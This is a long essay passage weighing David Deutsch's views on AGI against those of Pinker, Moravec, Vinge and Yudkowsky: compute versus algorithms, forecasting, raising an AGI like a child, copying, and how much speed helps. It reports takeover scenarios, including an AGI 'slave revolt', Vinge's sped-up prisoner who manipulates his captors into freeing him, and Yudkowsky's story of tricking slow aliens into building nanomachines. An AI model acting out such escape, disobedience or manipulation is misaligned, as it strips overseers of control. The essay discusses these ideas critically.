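In chess, computation replaced understanding well enough for programs to beat a world champion. McCarthy said that a program relying on brute force and known rules of thumb has to examine 200 million positions a second to do this. A human champion considers very few. He took this as a sign that chess programmers had substituted computation for understanding, and complained that they had behaved like geneticists who breed fruit flies to win races.

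McCarthy expected more from Go, which computers still played very badly in 2007. In his view, programs lacked the human ability to divide the board into smaller positions, analyse each one and then consider how they interact. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Its makers had trained neural networks on human games and on games the program played against itself, and combined them with search, rather than writing out the mechanism McCarthy described. This took both new ideas about learning and a great deal of computing power, so both sides can cite it as evidence.

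Researchers who want to measure the two contributions use a quantity called effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Physical compute is the number of operations used to train a system. Algorithmic efficiency is how much each operation achieves, compared with the methods of some starting year. Suppose developers use ten times as much physical compute as before, and new methods need only a third as much compute to reach the same score. Effective compute has then grown by a factor of 30. Because the two factors multiply, researchers use logarithms to calculate each one's share of the growth. The logarithm of 10 is about two-thirds of the logarithm of 30, so by this measure physical compute produced about two-thirds of the growth and algorithms about one-third.

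This works neatly only if the new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Suppose instead that the old method needs s³ units of compute to reach a score of s, and the new method needs 10s². Both need 1,000 units to reach a score of 10, so the new method saves nothing. To reach a score of 1,000, the old method needs a billion units and the new one needs ten million, a hundredfold saving.

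Now suppose that a laboratory switches to the new method while increasing its compute from 1,000 units to ten million, and its score rises from 10 to 1,000. If we imagine that it changed the method first, the score stayed at 10 until the compute increased, so we would attribute the whole gain to compute. If we imagine that it increased the compute first, the old method would have raised the score to about 215, and we would attribute the rest of the gain to the new method. The laboratory's records are the same either way, so we can't use them to work out how much of the progress came from software.

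Brute-force chess shows that a method's value can depend on computing power. A program that searches through positions plays poorly on a slow machine but at champion level on a fast one. Someone who tested it only on the slow machine might reasonably conclude that computer chess needed a better method.

Another problem with the split is that people use computers to find better algorithms. Moravec hoped in the 1970s that a growing computer would be "a platform to evolve the algorithms". Turing expected to find a good learning program by teaching one version, seeing how well it learned, and trying another. Each trial takes machine time, so researchers with faster machines can reject bad ideas sooner. A shortage of software may therefore result partly from an earlier shortage of hardware.

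For the same reason, we should be careful when a new model outperforms an older one despite using less training compute, even though this looks like the cleanest test. Something other than the size of the training run must have improved, but it could be the algorithm, the data, or the amount of calculation the model does when it answers a question. The developers may also have learned what to do from earlier experiments on large machines, and the compute for those experiments isn't counted in the final training run.

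None of this would do much to persuade Deutsch, because the formula measures progress by test scores, and he doesn't accept that better scores bring anyone closer to a program that creates explanations. Computing power has clearly been one of the limits on progress towards AGI as the forecasters define it. By Deutsch's definition, there has been no progress to attribute to either software or computing power.

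### What would show that language models lead to AGI?

Deutsch told Sana that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, help him write perhaps twice as fast as before, and that he expects AI to speed up human progress greatly, as printing and the internet did. He thinks the technology is going in "a great direction", but one that is "almost the opposite" of the direction that leads to AGI. In his view, language models lack the right kind of program, which nobody yet understands even in principle.

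Gustav Söderström, the co-president of Spotify and one of the interviewers, challenged this. Language models produce writing that many readers can't distinguish from a person's, so he reasoned that either the models do what people do or their makers have found another way to get the same results. He thought the first explanation was simpler because engineers had roughly copied the nerve cell.

Deutsch replied that much of what people do creates no knowledge. When he adds 357 to 753 in his head, he is following a procedure towards a fixed goal. A gardener, by contrast, has no fixed idea of what the garden should be and keeps guessing at it while she works. So a model could match much of what people produce without creating knowledge as the gardener does.

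The reply does show that similar output is weak evidence of a similar process. But it also lets Deutsch say that anything a language model does must have been the uncreative kind of work. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments* does this when it asserts that the models only "remix" their training data. To test that claim, someone would have to say in advance what would count as more than a remix.

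Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed such a test in a conversation with Deutsch on 24 September 2025, the date given in SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if it* reports that he imagined a future model, GPT-8, that had worked out quantum gravity (a theory that would unite quantum physics with Einstein's account of gravity) and could tell the story of how it did so. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your*, Deutsch agreed this would be convincing if the model could explain why it chose the problem and how it solved it. He regards choosing one's own motivations as the main part of human thinking.

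This is a concession, because if GPT-8 descended from today's language models and passed, it would be very hard to argue that those models had been heading in almost the opposite direction from AGI.

However, language models learn from many examples of people explaining why they did things, so a model could tell a convincing story about its motives whether or not it was true. Testers would have to compare the story with records of what the system did, and check that no person had chosen the problem for it.

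Failing the test would also not show that a system lacks general intelligence, because no human has solved quantum gravity and Deutsch considers every human a universal explainer. A fairer test would keep his conditions but use a smaller problem. A system would have to find a gap in an existing explanation without being told where to look, propose an explanation that nobody had supplied, and abandon or repair it when criticism revealed a fault. If language models did this repeatedly in different subjects, that should count heavily against Deutsch's view, even if none of the discoveries was important.

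It is less clear that Deutsch would accept such evidence. When Sana's interviewers asked what would be a sign of AGI, he said it would be a book or paper explaining what general intelligence is and why a program with a certain property would have it, not something in the machine. This seems to conflict with what he told Altman, because GPT-8 might solve quantum gravity while nobody, including its makers, had a theory of how it thinks.

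Perhaps he meant that a theory would be the first sign, and that a machine's achievements could convince him later. But making a general intelligence can't require a theory, because evolution made human beings without one. A commenter in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* used this example against Deutsch's claim that evolutionary programs couldn't produce an AGI unless the judges selecting among them already had the ability in question. The commenter argued that selection needs only some information about which candidates are better. Training a language model differs from biological evolution, and it may never produce an explainer. But the example does show that a builder's ignorance of how a mind works doesn't prove that the builder has failed to make one.

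### Can anybody predict the date?

Moravec thought that the arrival of intelligent machines was "paced by the growth of computing power", so he could forecast it by extending a line on a graph. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines used the same method, according to Scene Wiki's *Hans Moravec*. In a rebuttal summarised on that page, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, objected that Moravec had used this method in 1988 to predict human-level AI by 2010. Moravec's forecast of processing power was almost exactly right, according to the page, but human-level AI did not arrive by 2010. Moravec's own account gives a later date for his 1980s forecast, 2020 or 2030, but that was for an affordable computer with the power of a brain.

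His later hardware forecast has also held up well. In 1998 he expected cheap machines to have the necessary power in the 2020s, and graphics cards that cost around $2,000 now perform roughly 10¹⁴ simple arithmetic operations a second. This is a forecast of when a program as efficient as the brain could run cheaply. AGI could come earlier on a large and expensive machine or with a program more efficient than the brain's, or much later if nobody has found a suitable program by then.

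Followers of Popper doubt that anybody can forecast that discovery. Anyone who could say today exactly what a future theory will contain would already have the theory, so nobody can foresee the content of new knowledge. Deutsch told Sana that he couldn't predict humanity's future even one year ahead, and agreed with Söderström that this is because we don't know what knowledge people will create. He would like to see some theoretical progress on AGI so that he could at least estimate whether the rest will be quick or slow. McCarthy reached a similar position independently of Popper. He thought that AI needed fundamental new ideas, so nobody could predict when it would reach human level. In the 1980s he would say only that it would take between 5 and 500 years.

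The argument is right that we can't predict the content of future knowledge, but it proves less about when that knowledge will arrive or how fast it will grow. The fall in transistor prices that Moravec charted depended on a long series of inventions. He couldn't have described those inventions in 1974, yet he predicted their combined effect on the price of computing fairly well. So people can sometimes predict how fast knowledge in a field will grow without knowing what it will be.

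Deutsch has an answer in his story about calendars, which commenters in the LessWrong thread quoted. All of the thousands of dates he had seen began with 19, until one day they began with 20. The change didn't surprise him, because he understood how calendars work. A trend deserves trust only if there is an explanation of why it should continue. Chip-making had such an explanation, since engineers knew for decades that they could keep making transistors smaller. The forecasts for AGI need an explanation of why more computing power should produce the missing program, but Moravec offered only the hope that researchers would find the program once they had good enough machines to experiment on.

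The difficulty of predicting when AGI will arrive is no more reason to expect it late than soon. Deutsch and Siskin report Deutsch's view that AGI is inevitable but shows no sign of being imminent. But if only one idea is missing, somebody could have that idea next week, and there might be no sign beforehand.

If software has been the only obstacle, the first AGI will have far more computing power available than it needs, which forecasters call a hardware overhang. On McCarthy's view, a computer from 1977 would have been enough. Today's home computers are at least tens of thousands of times faster, so an AGI discovered now could run very fast from the start.

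## In what respects would an AGI be like a child?

An AGI on very fast hardware might still know almost nothing when first switched on. Turing suggested writing a child's mind and then educating it. He divided the making of an adult mind into three parts: its state at birth, its education, and the rest of its experience. Programmers who imitated an adult directly would have to reproduce the results of all three, so he thought it more practical to start with a child, for which they would have to write only the first.

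Turing hoped that the program for a child's mind would be small. He guessed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He expected educating the machine to take about as much work as educating a human child, despite the speed of its components. He thought it would need private lessons, because other children would make fun of it at school. It might have no legs or eyes, but he cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as evidence that education only requires some way for teacher and pupil to communicate in both directions.

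Deutsch and his followers compare an AGI to a child in at least five respects: both begin with little knowledge, learn by guessing what other people mean, take their values from a culture, can disobey, and are owed rights. Hardware speed matters more for some of these than for others.

What an AGI knows at the start depends on what its makers put into the program. A faster processor can't add to that starting knowledge, though it may help the AGI learn faster.

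Faster hardware would let an AGI make more guesses about what people mean, because the guesses are computations. In the conversation with Walker, Pinker said that children learn language by working out why the people around them are making noises, and Deutsch agreed that they are forming explanations. But a child often has to hear the speaker's next remark to find out whether a guess was right, and a fast AGI would have to wait for it too.

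As for values, *The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence* predicts that AIs will absorb our culture, including its bad ideas, because their lives will begin in it. Faster hardware wouldn't change which culture an AGI is born into, but it could affect who passes that culture on. An hour between lessons would last about six weeks for a mind running a thousand times faster than its teachers. If the AGI spent that time with books or other AGIs, its teachers might influence it less than parents influence a child.

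The ability to disobey comes from the program, so a slow AGI could refuse an order as easily as a fast one, though people would have less time to respond to the fast one. Rights don't depend on speed either, since Deutsch bases them on the ability to create explanations. But speed would matter in sentencing. Deutsch suggests that courts could fine a criminal AGI, and a fine would work at any speed. A year in prison, however, would be a thousand years of experience for an AGI that thought a thousand times faster than we do.

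### Rewards and punishments

Turing built a simple child machine that learned from rewards and punishments. A reward made it more likely to repeat what it had just done, and a punishment made it less likely. He taught it a few things, but thought his methods were too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

Turing also saw a limit to teaching by reward and punishment. If each one answers a single yes-or-no question, twenty of them can distinguish only about a million possibilities (2²⁰), far too few to pick out a poem. A child who had to discover the text of "Casabianca" this way, with a blow for every "no", would be hit many times. So Turing wanted the teacher to have "unemotional" channels as well, such as a language for giving orders. In one design, the machine would accept everything its teacher said as true. When the teacher told it to do its homework, it would start automatically.

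Deutsch thinks a mind built to obey in this way couldn't be an AGI. In his 2019 essay, he contrasts an AGI with a chess program, which has a fixed goal and a tree of possible moves too large to search completely. Programmers have improved such programs by steadily narrowing the search to the branches likely to lead to a win. An AGI has to be able to look for a better goal, under constraints that nobody knows in advance. It might play for an interesting position instead of a win, or invent a new game. Deutsch calls rewards and punishments "poison" to an AGI because, if they dominated its decisions, it would avoid the thoughts that might lead it to something new.

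Rewarding originality wouldn't avoid the problem, because a pupil who disobeys to earn a reward is still obeying. Deutsch makes this point with a joke about compulsory lessons in disobedience, with extra credit for pupils who don't turn up. This is a good argument against training an AGI entirely by reward, but it doesn't show that every reward does damage. In *The Deutsch Files III* (Naval, 2024), Deutsch says that schools teach obedience and suppress creativity, yet people make progress anyway. If he is right about schools, human minds can evidently withstand a good deal of training in obedience.

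### Taking Children Seriously

Some critical rationalists go further and connect raising an AGI to Taking Children Seriously, a theory of parenting that opposes coercing children. In *Taking Children Seriously*, a talk to the Oxford Karl Popper Society, Sarah Fitz-Claridge (2021) compared the supposed differences between adults and children to those that people once used to justify not taking women seriously. According to the Taking Children Seriously website, children should do what they themselves think is right, without any pressure, but they also have a right to hear what their parents think is moral.

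The link to Popper is the role of criticism in learning. A parent who forces a child to act on an idea hasn't answered the child's objections to it, and the child may learn to stop raising objections. *The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence* concludes that AI researchers should be learning now how to be good parents.

Accepting Popper's theory of knowledge doesn't commit anyone to this theory of parenting. In *What is the relationship between Karl Popper's epistemology*, Fitz-Claridge recalls that none of the eminent Popperians she met in the early days agreed with Deutsch about what Popper's ideas imply for children. Popper himself wanted television heavily regulated, partly to protect the young. Fitz-Claridge also warns that people who derive the parenting theory from epistemology alone can leave out the commitment and love it needs.

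Naval objected to Deutsch that some mistakes, such as taking a very addictive drug, are irreversible, and that some skills are much harder to learn later in life, so parents may have to insist on them early. Deutsch replied that children already take drugs in a society that allows adults to use force to stop them, so the objection needs a further theory that treating children as people would make matters worse. That is fair, but Deutsch didn't offer the evidence his own view needs that it would make matters better.

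The two objections apply differently to an AGI than to a child. Its makers might be able to preserve its capacity to learn as it ages, so early lessons would be less urgent. They might also be able to restore it from a saved copy after it had harmed itself, but that wouldn't help anyone else it had harmed.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2022) argued in a discussion on his blog that Deutsch is confused about AI safety. He suggested that if giving an AGI our values makes it a slave, then a successful upbringing makes a child one too. When a commenter replied that the wrong lies in denying freedom of choice and thought, Häggström asked whether the commenter was for or against raising children to behave well.

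Deutsch wants AGIs to join our culture, and he objects to making them unable to question what they have learned. But that doesn't tell programmers what to put in the first version of the program. Parents don't design their child's inborn tendencies, whereas an AGI's makers would have to choose which to include, if any.

### Could an AGI be intelligent and obedient?

Deutsch told Walker that making AGIs carry out huge computations for us would be slavery, and that the most plausible AGI disaster is a slave revolt. Pinker asked why a powerful computer would care whether it was a slave. Following the philosopher David Hume, he argued that a system's goals are separate from its intelligence. A machine whose makers had chosen its goals might be happy as a slave, though this was false when people claimed it of human slaves. Such a machine could work on a new melody or cure without wanting to get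 up and walk around.

Deutsch replied that he wouldn't call that machine general, because a creative system can't also be obedient. He argued first that nobody can tell in advance what knowledge a problem will require. Someone in 1900 who wanted plentiful electricity by 2000 would not have known that one solution depended on the properties of the uranium atom. If they had built a machine that couldn't think about uranium, it would never have invented nuclear power.

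Pinker accepted that a creative machine needs unrestricted knowledge but asked why it needs unrestricted goals. Deutsch said that a creative system always faces conflicts between goals. The machine of 1900 would have to decide whether to pursue steam engines, electrochemistry or solar energy. It would need values to make that decision, and it would have to be able to change them, or it would stop making progress once it had exhausted the possibilities of its original values.

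This example isn't enough to support Deutsch's claim, because steam and solar energy are means of producing electricity, and a machine could switch between them without changing its final goal. Deutsch makes a better argument in the 2019 essay, where he writes that objectives are ideas like any others, and that people create and revise them as they think. Someone who sets out to generate electricity may realise that they really wanted warm houses, and start working on insulation. A machine that couldn't revise its goal in this way would miss some good solutions.

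But even if an AGI must be able to revise all its goals, it needn't end up wanting freedom. People can question their affection for their children, and most keep it. So Deutsch gives a good reason to doubt that anyone could guarantee an AGI's obedience, but he doesn't show that an obedient AGI is impossible or that a revolt is likely. His argument also means that a good upbringing can't guarantee good behaviour. He told Walker that we have no foolproof way of raising moral people but are "incredibly good" at it, since at most about one child in 100 million grows up to be a serious danger to society.

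### Inborn drives and a library

Even if Deutsch's figure is right, it comes from human children, who are born with some tendencies already in place. Pinker pointed out that newborns try to look at faces and respond to human voices, including their mother's. By three months they track objects and pay attention to people. If these inborn tendencies help children care about other people, an AGI without them might turn out differently after the same upbringing.

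Deutsch can answer that inborn tendencies don't fix how anyone behaves. In the Oxford Martin School version of his essay, he says that one of the human brain's unique achievements is understanding that it can be wrong to obey one's own instincts. But a person who overrides an instinct still started with it. An AGI would start with whatever its makers had supplied, and nobody knows how much of a child's social learning depends on inborn tendencies.

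An AGI might also learn from a large amount of text before it interacts with anyone. *Raise a child, not a god* (2025), a column in the Manila Bulletin, objects that developers have done the opposite of what Turing proposed by producing "adult" AIs from enormous amounts of text. It calls this cramming and recommends tasks of increasing difficulty, with checks on competence along the way.

A critical rationalist would say that a program can store a library without understanding any of it. But if this kind of training produced an AGI, it might know more facts than its teachers when they first met, yet have no experience of living with anybody. Deutsch thinks AGI will come about in some other way. Whether an AGI begins with little knowledge therefore depends partly on how people build it.

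### Can anybody upload knowledge?

*The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence* claims that nobody can upload knowledge into a mind. This draws on Popper's criticism of what he called the "bucket theory", the idea that a mind is a container into which experience pours knowledge. The post argues that if somebody edits an AI's memory, the AI hasn't criticised the new idea or connected it to what it already thinks.

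Most of what a child learns is already known to somebody, so the argument has to cover existing knowledge as well as new discoveries. According to Fitz-Claridge, Deutsch thinks it does because a mind cannot distinguish an idea that is new to the world from one that is new only to itself, so it has to create both in the same way.

It is plausible that nobody can give an AGI understanding by inserting sentences into its memory. If a programmer adds a physics textbook, the AGI can recite it but may not be able to use it. However, copying a whole AGI doesn't require inserting ideas into an existing mind. Suppose an AGI has spent twenty years learning physics by guessing and criticism, and somebody copies its program and memory onto a second computer. The copy can do whatever the original can. Deutsch holds that a person is a running program, so he could hardly deny that the copy understands physics.

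Even if the first AGI has to learn everything for itself, its copies would start with what it had learned. If a thousand AGIs share that education, its twenty years average about a week each. Saving the program would also let teachers return to an earlier stage and try a different education, which no human parent can do. Deutsch would have moral objections to some of this, but they wouldn't make it impossible. He asks in the 2012 essay whether deleting one of several identical copies would be murder or a minor assault.

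It might be possible to transfer one skill from one AGI to another, which is more than inserting a sentence but less than copying a whole mind. This might be very hard if each idea depends on thousands of others, but nobody can rule it out without knowing how the program stores ideas. Also, if genes supply some of a newborn's mental contents, as Deutsch accepts, then a mind doesn't have to create all its own knowledge. He could reply that evolution created that knowledge and that it isn't explanatory, but then the requirement that a mind create its own knowledge would apply only to explanations.

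### What do copies cost?

Deutsch first discussed the drawback of making copies when he replied to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who had suggested that nobody could punish an AGI because it could always restore itself from a copy. Deutsch answered that an AGI that runs a copy of itself has to share its possessions, including hardware, with the copy. He compared an AGI that uses a backup to escape punishment to a gangster who sends his men to commit crimes and take the blame, which existing law can already deal with.

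Deutsch told Naval that if a copy of an AGI runs on the same computer as the original, each gets half the memory and processor time. If the copy runs on another computer, somebody has to buy that computer. An AGI would want to live and work on problems it liked, so it would need to pay for the resources. Deutsch therefore expects copying to add a lot of creativity but not to cause an explosion. He also thinks society can adjust its rules on property and voting, including whether a billion copies should have a billion votes or share one.

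This is a good argument against the idea of unlimited free copies, but it doesn't answer the point about education. Two AGIs that share a computer each have half the hardware but all of the knowledge. Copying an AGI onto a new computer costs only the price of the computer, whereas a new child AGI also needs an upbringing. The copy could also immediately start earning money to pay for its hardware.

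Faster hardware also makes it easier to run many copies of an AGI. A computer that could run one AGI at ten thousand times human speed could instead run ten thousand at human speed, if it had enough memory. So although speed can't give the first AGI any knowledge, it can help determine how many educated AGIs there are soon afterwards.

Deutsch's limit on numbers also assumes that AGIs own their computers and decide for themselves whether to make copies. Without these rights, a company could copy its best AGI whenever the extra work was worth more than the hardware. Deutsch also suggested that a rogue programmer might create billions of AGIs illegally. In an interview with Filan (2026), *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi, the chief of staff at a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, defends property rights for AIs for a different reason, which is that he thinks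 they would make humans safer.

A critical rationalist has another reason to prefer separate upbringings. A thousand copies of an educated AGI would begin with the same mistakes and blind spots, so at first they would be worse at criticising one another than a thousand people who had grown up separately. The copies would diverge as they worked on different problems, but an error they all started with might go unnoticed until someone with a different education pointed it out.

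## How much would a child gain from running a thousand times faster?

Suppose somebody writes the program for an AGI child and runs it on hardware that makes it think a thousand times faster than a human child. If growing up consisted only of thinking, the 18 years a human child takes would shrink to less than a week. The AGI child would need longer than that, because part of growing up consists of waiting for other people to speak, for a body to move or for an experiment to finish, and faster hardware doesn't shorten those waits.

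Let w be the share of childhood that would have to pass however fast the child thought, and let k be the speed-up. Then the time the child needs is

18 × (w + (1 − w)/k) years.

If w is 0.1, for example, the child spends 1.8 years waiting and 16.2 years thinking. At a thousand times the speed, the thinking takes about six days, but the waiting still takes 1.8 years. Computer scientists call this rule Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors can't speed up the part of a job that has to run one step at a time.

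| Waiting share w | Time to grow up, thinking 1,000 times faster | Time to grow up, thinking a million times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 16.2 years | 16.2 years |
| 0.5 | 9 years | 9 years |
| 0.1 | 1.8 years | 1.8 years |
| 0.01 | 72 days | 66 days |
| 0 | 6.6 days | 9.5 minutes |

However fast the hardware, the child can't grow up more than 1/w times faster. When w is 0.1, the limit is ten times, and a thousandfold hardware speed-up already makes the child grow up 9.9 times faster. Making the hardware another thousand times faster would then save less than a week, whereas halving the waiting would save almost eleven months. The gain therefore depends mostly on w, which nobody has measured.

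### Seven minutes for every word

People speak at about 150 words a minute, or one word every 0.4 seconds. For a child running a thousand times faster, each word would take nearly seven minutes. If a parent said "Put your cup on the table before it falls", the child would need an hour of its own time to hear the sentence. If the cup fell off the table, it would take more than six minutes to reach the floor. While the parents slept for eight hours, the child would live through eleven months.

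The child could use some of this time to work out several things the parent might be about to say, and notice which of them the next word ruled out. But if w were 0.1 and the child stayed awake throughout, it would wait for 1,800 years of its own time to do 16 years' worth of growing up. No child would sit idle for that long, so its upbringing couldn't really be a faster version of the human one.

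The makers of an AGI could avoid this boredom by pausing the AGI. In Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010), people raise digital creatures called digients. One of them, Jax, has to wait for a software upgrade before he can join his friends in a new virtual world. He sometimes wishes his owner would suspend him until the upgrade is ready, so that no time would seem to have passed. An AGI's makers could likewise run it at human speed during conversations and at full speed when it was alone. This would remove the boredom, but the child would still need the number of calendar years shown in the table.

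### Why the gain might be small

In their conversation with Walker, Deutsch and Pinker agreed that a fast mind would often have to wait. Pinker said that nobody can deduce everything from the positions of the particles in the universe, so people have to explore the world at the rate it allows, for example by running a randomised trial to find out whether a treatment works. Deutsch added that an AGI trying to improve its own hardware would also need experiments, which take time "no matter how fast it thinks". He therefore considers runaway self-improvement one of the least plausible parts of stories about AI doom.

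The argument from experiments is clearly right about discovery. If doctors have to follow patients for five years, a researcher who thinks a thousand times faster may design the trial in a minute but will still wait five years for the result. But a child mostly learns things that somebody already knows. It can read the result of the trial without repeating it, so by this argument, w should be large for a scientist at the frontier and smaller for a child.

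Some knowledge isn't in any book, though. A child can only learn whether a friend keeps promises by seeing what the friend does after making some. Chiang's novella is about this kind of experience. Ana, who raises Jax, meets two researchers whose company hopes to build a pure intellect that is complete when switched on, and she thinks they will never get one. In a passage that Gizmodo quotes, she concludes that the common sense that comes from twenty years in the world takes twenty years to create, because experience is "algorithmically incompressible".

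Data are incompressible, in the technical sense, if no program much shorter than the data can produce them. A million random digits are almost certainly incompressible, so nobody can leave any of them out, but a fast printer will still print them sooner than a slow one. Similarly, if Ana is right that no short list of rules can replace twenty years of experience, the fast child needs all twenty years, but they could be twenty of its own years, which take about a week of calendar time. To show that it needs twenty calendar years, she would also have to show that the experience can only come from a world that moves at human speed.

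Chiang gives his characters reasons to believe that. One company wants to train digients as companions for its customers. It expects to run them faster than real time while they learn from one another, but thinks each will need months to become attached to a human. When the virtual world where Jax lives shuts down, the owners make a private copy of it. Processing power is so cheap that they can run dozens of continents, but Jax has hardly anybody to talk to there except tutors, and he becomes bored and restless. Ana also thinks he should have some experience of love and work before he makes permanent decisions about either. *The Everyday Life of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a scholarly article on the novella, also emphasises how knowledge and experience build up gradually through everyday life.

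But the novella also includes a shortcut, because a trained digient can be copied. A trainer spends several years raising a digient called Andro who will work for anyone, and his company then sells hundreds of thousands of copies. In any case, Chiang decided how digients learn, so the story can illustrate the view and its consequences, but it can't be evidence that real minds would learn the same way.

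In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) gave a different reason why extra speed might achieve little. He imagined a dog's mind running very fast and asked whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would add up to any human insight. At a thousand times normal speed, those thousand years would take one year. Presumably they would not produce human insight, even if the dog never had to wait (w = 0), because its program would still produce only a dog's thoughts.

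Vinge added that the result might be different if somebody cleverly rewired the dog's mind before running it fast. Deutsch could accept all of this, because he also thinks that the program is what matters and that a dog doesn't have the right one. The dog example shows that speed can't replace the right program. But an AGI child has that program by definition, so we can't use the example to judge how much the child would gain from running faster.

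Vinge expected a human mind to gain a great deal from running faster. He imagined a prisoner whose captors think a million times more slowly than he does. Over some years of his own time, the prisoner could devise "helpful advice" that would lead them to set him free. Five of the prisoner's years would pass in less than three minutes for the captors. He would have to wait for their replies, and a ten-second reply would seem to him to take almost four months. But a dozen such replies would take the captors only two minutes, so they might not notice any delay.

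Vinge called such a mind "weakly superhuman" and thought it would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time. Bostrom's speed superintelligence is much the same idea. Three weeks would be more than 57,000 years for the prisoner. Vinge thought a mind whose capacity never grows would start to resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years. If he is right, a fast mind eventually needs to change. But an AGI child that needed only 18 years of thinking would be grown up long before this became a problem.

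### How to shorten the wait

The most obvious way to reduce w is to give the child recordings. A child who heard twelve hours of speech a day would hear about 700 million words in 18 years. A transcript would fit on a memory stick. Reading it non-stop at 250 words a minute would take more than five years, but a mind a thousand times faster would finish in two days. It could also watch recorded speech at any speed, which it couldn't do with a living speaker.

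A recording can help a child find mistakes, even though it can't answer questions or show the effect of what the child has just said. The child can pause a recorded conversation, use its current idea of what the speakers mean to guess what comes next, and then check the guess. This process of guessing and criticism doesn't require anyone else to be present.

Pinker told Walker that a child needs about three years to learn to speak, whereas GPT-4, one of OpenAI's language models, would need the equivalent of 30,000 years. He meant this as evidence that children learn differently. But OpenAI didn't have to wait 30,000 years, because the text already existed and computers could process it as fast as the hardware allowed. Deutsch doesn't think that such a model is creative, so he wouldn't say that it had grown up. Still, GPT-4 shows that fast hardware can make up for very inefficient learning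 when the material is already recorded.

A simulated world can remove the waiting if the whole subject fits inside the computer. One commenter on *The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence* pointed out that AlphaZero needed only four hours of playing against itself to become the strongest chess player in the world. It never waited for an opponent to move, and the rules determined who had won. A defender of the post replied that self-play works for chess but not for poetry, and that the programmers, not the program, knew this.

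Relying on simulation would limit what a child could learn. A simulated kitchen could teach a child that cups fall and break, but it couldn't correct a mistake about cups that its makers had built into it. To learn poetry in simulation, a child would need simulated readers, and anyone who could simulate readers well enough would probably have created an AGI already.

People already use their imaginations to avoid waiting. Vinge observed that animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, because each possibility has to be tried in the real world. Humans can imagine the possibilities instead, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A child who can imagine a cup falling doesn't have to drop one to find out what happens. But people can only accurately imagine what they already partly understand, so imagination would help an educated AGI more than a new one.

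The child could also talk to another AGI child running at the same speed without long gaps between words. The first two would both be ignorant, though, and if they spent most of their time together, they might grow up with a culture that people couldn't understand. In Chiang's story, a group of hobbyists isolates some digients so that they will live as aliens with their own culture. An outsider who watches a video of them can't make sense of anything they do.

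Waiting becomes less of a problem once one AGI has grown up, because it can teach others at their own speed. Suppose the first AGI learned from people, with a waiting share of 0.1, and took 1.8 years. If a fast teacher reduced the waiting share to 0.01, its pupils would need only 72 days. So w depends partly on who else is there, and it could fall quickly after the first upbringing.

A thousand copies of the child couldn't make a five-year trial finish early, but they could follow a thousand trials at once, or live with a thousand different families. Afterwards they could tell one another what happened, at full speed. This would work better for some subjects than for others, because hearing about a friendship isn't the same as having one. Copies also wouldn't help when each experiment depends on the result of the one before.

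### Learning more from each observation

A fast mind might also need fewer observations, if it thought harder about each one or chose them better. A commenter on the Critical Rationalist post described Adam and Eve, two robot scientists that generated hypotheses about yeast, designed experiments to rule out as many hypotheses as possible, and ran those experiments in an automated laboratory. The yeast grew no faster, but the robots needed fewer experiments because they chose them better.

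Eliezer Yudkowsky took this idea much further in *That Alien Message*, a story from 2008. People on Earth see stars flicker in a pattern that encodes one bit a second. The flickering stops after about a month and a half, when they have received roughly four million bits, which seem to form a grid. The next grid comes ten years later. By then, two theories have survived: the grid is either a picture of objects in five-dimensional space or a stage in a simple computation. The new grid fits the picture theory but looks nothing like what the computation should have produced. After a few more grids, physicists can predict what the next one will look like.

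The grids turn out to be frames of a video from aliens who live very slowly. The humans pretend to be stupid, gain access to the aliens' version of the internet, read their physics papers, and trick one of them into mixing chemicals that build tiny machines. By then, half a billion years have passed for the humans since the aliens first spoke to them, but only three days for the aliens. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein learned far less than he could have from the evidence he had. He claims that a superintelligence watching a video of a falling apple would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame.

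Yudkowsky believes in the probabilistic theory of knowledge that Popperians reject, but the physicists in his story behave very much as Popper said scientists should. They guess theories between frames, and the next frame refutes some of the guesses. The story illustrates how much a mind can do while it waits, but after ten years of thinking the physicists still couldn't decide between their last two theories and needed another frame.

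The story also changes much more than speed. Half a billion years in three days is a speed-up of about 60 billion. A child running a thousand times faster would have only 40 seconds of its own time for each frame of a film at 25 frames a second. Yudkowsky's humans are also a whole planet of people with an average IQ of 140. Above all, they are educated, with centuries of mathematics and physics to apply to the first grid, whereas a new AGI, on Deutsch's view, would have almost no knowledge to apply to an apple.

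Yudkowsky accepts that there are limits to what anyone can learn from an observation. On average, one bit of information can eliminate no more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how probable they are. An observation completely unrelated to a fact provides no information about it. A falling apple may contain a lot of information about gravity, but a child can't learn from it the English word for apple, or whether the owner minds people eating it.

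Even Yudkowsky's humans spend most of their time waiting. A million years pass before the aliens show them how to reply, and most people spend those years frozen. Because the humans think 60 billion times faster than normal, waiting takes up nearly all of the three days that pass for the aliens, as Amdahl's law predicts for a very large k. But three days is still far too short for the aliens to notice what is happening.

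w probably varies a lot between subjects. It might be close to zero for mathematics, where a child needs little more than books and time to think, and close to one for friendship. After its first week, a child running a thousand times faster could have spent 19 years reading and thinking, but at most 168 hours with any human being. It might know more mathematics than its teachers but never have kept a secret for a month, so neither "a normal child" nor "an adult after a week" would describe it well.

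### Does hardware speed make no difference?

*The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence* claims that knowledge creation has no direct connection with hardware speed. This is the strong form of premise 3. Taken literally, it means that the same mind would learn no sooner on faster hardware. The weak form is only that speed is not sufficient for creating knowledge.

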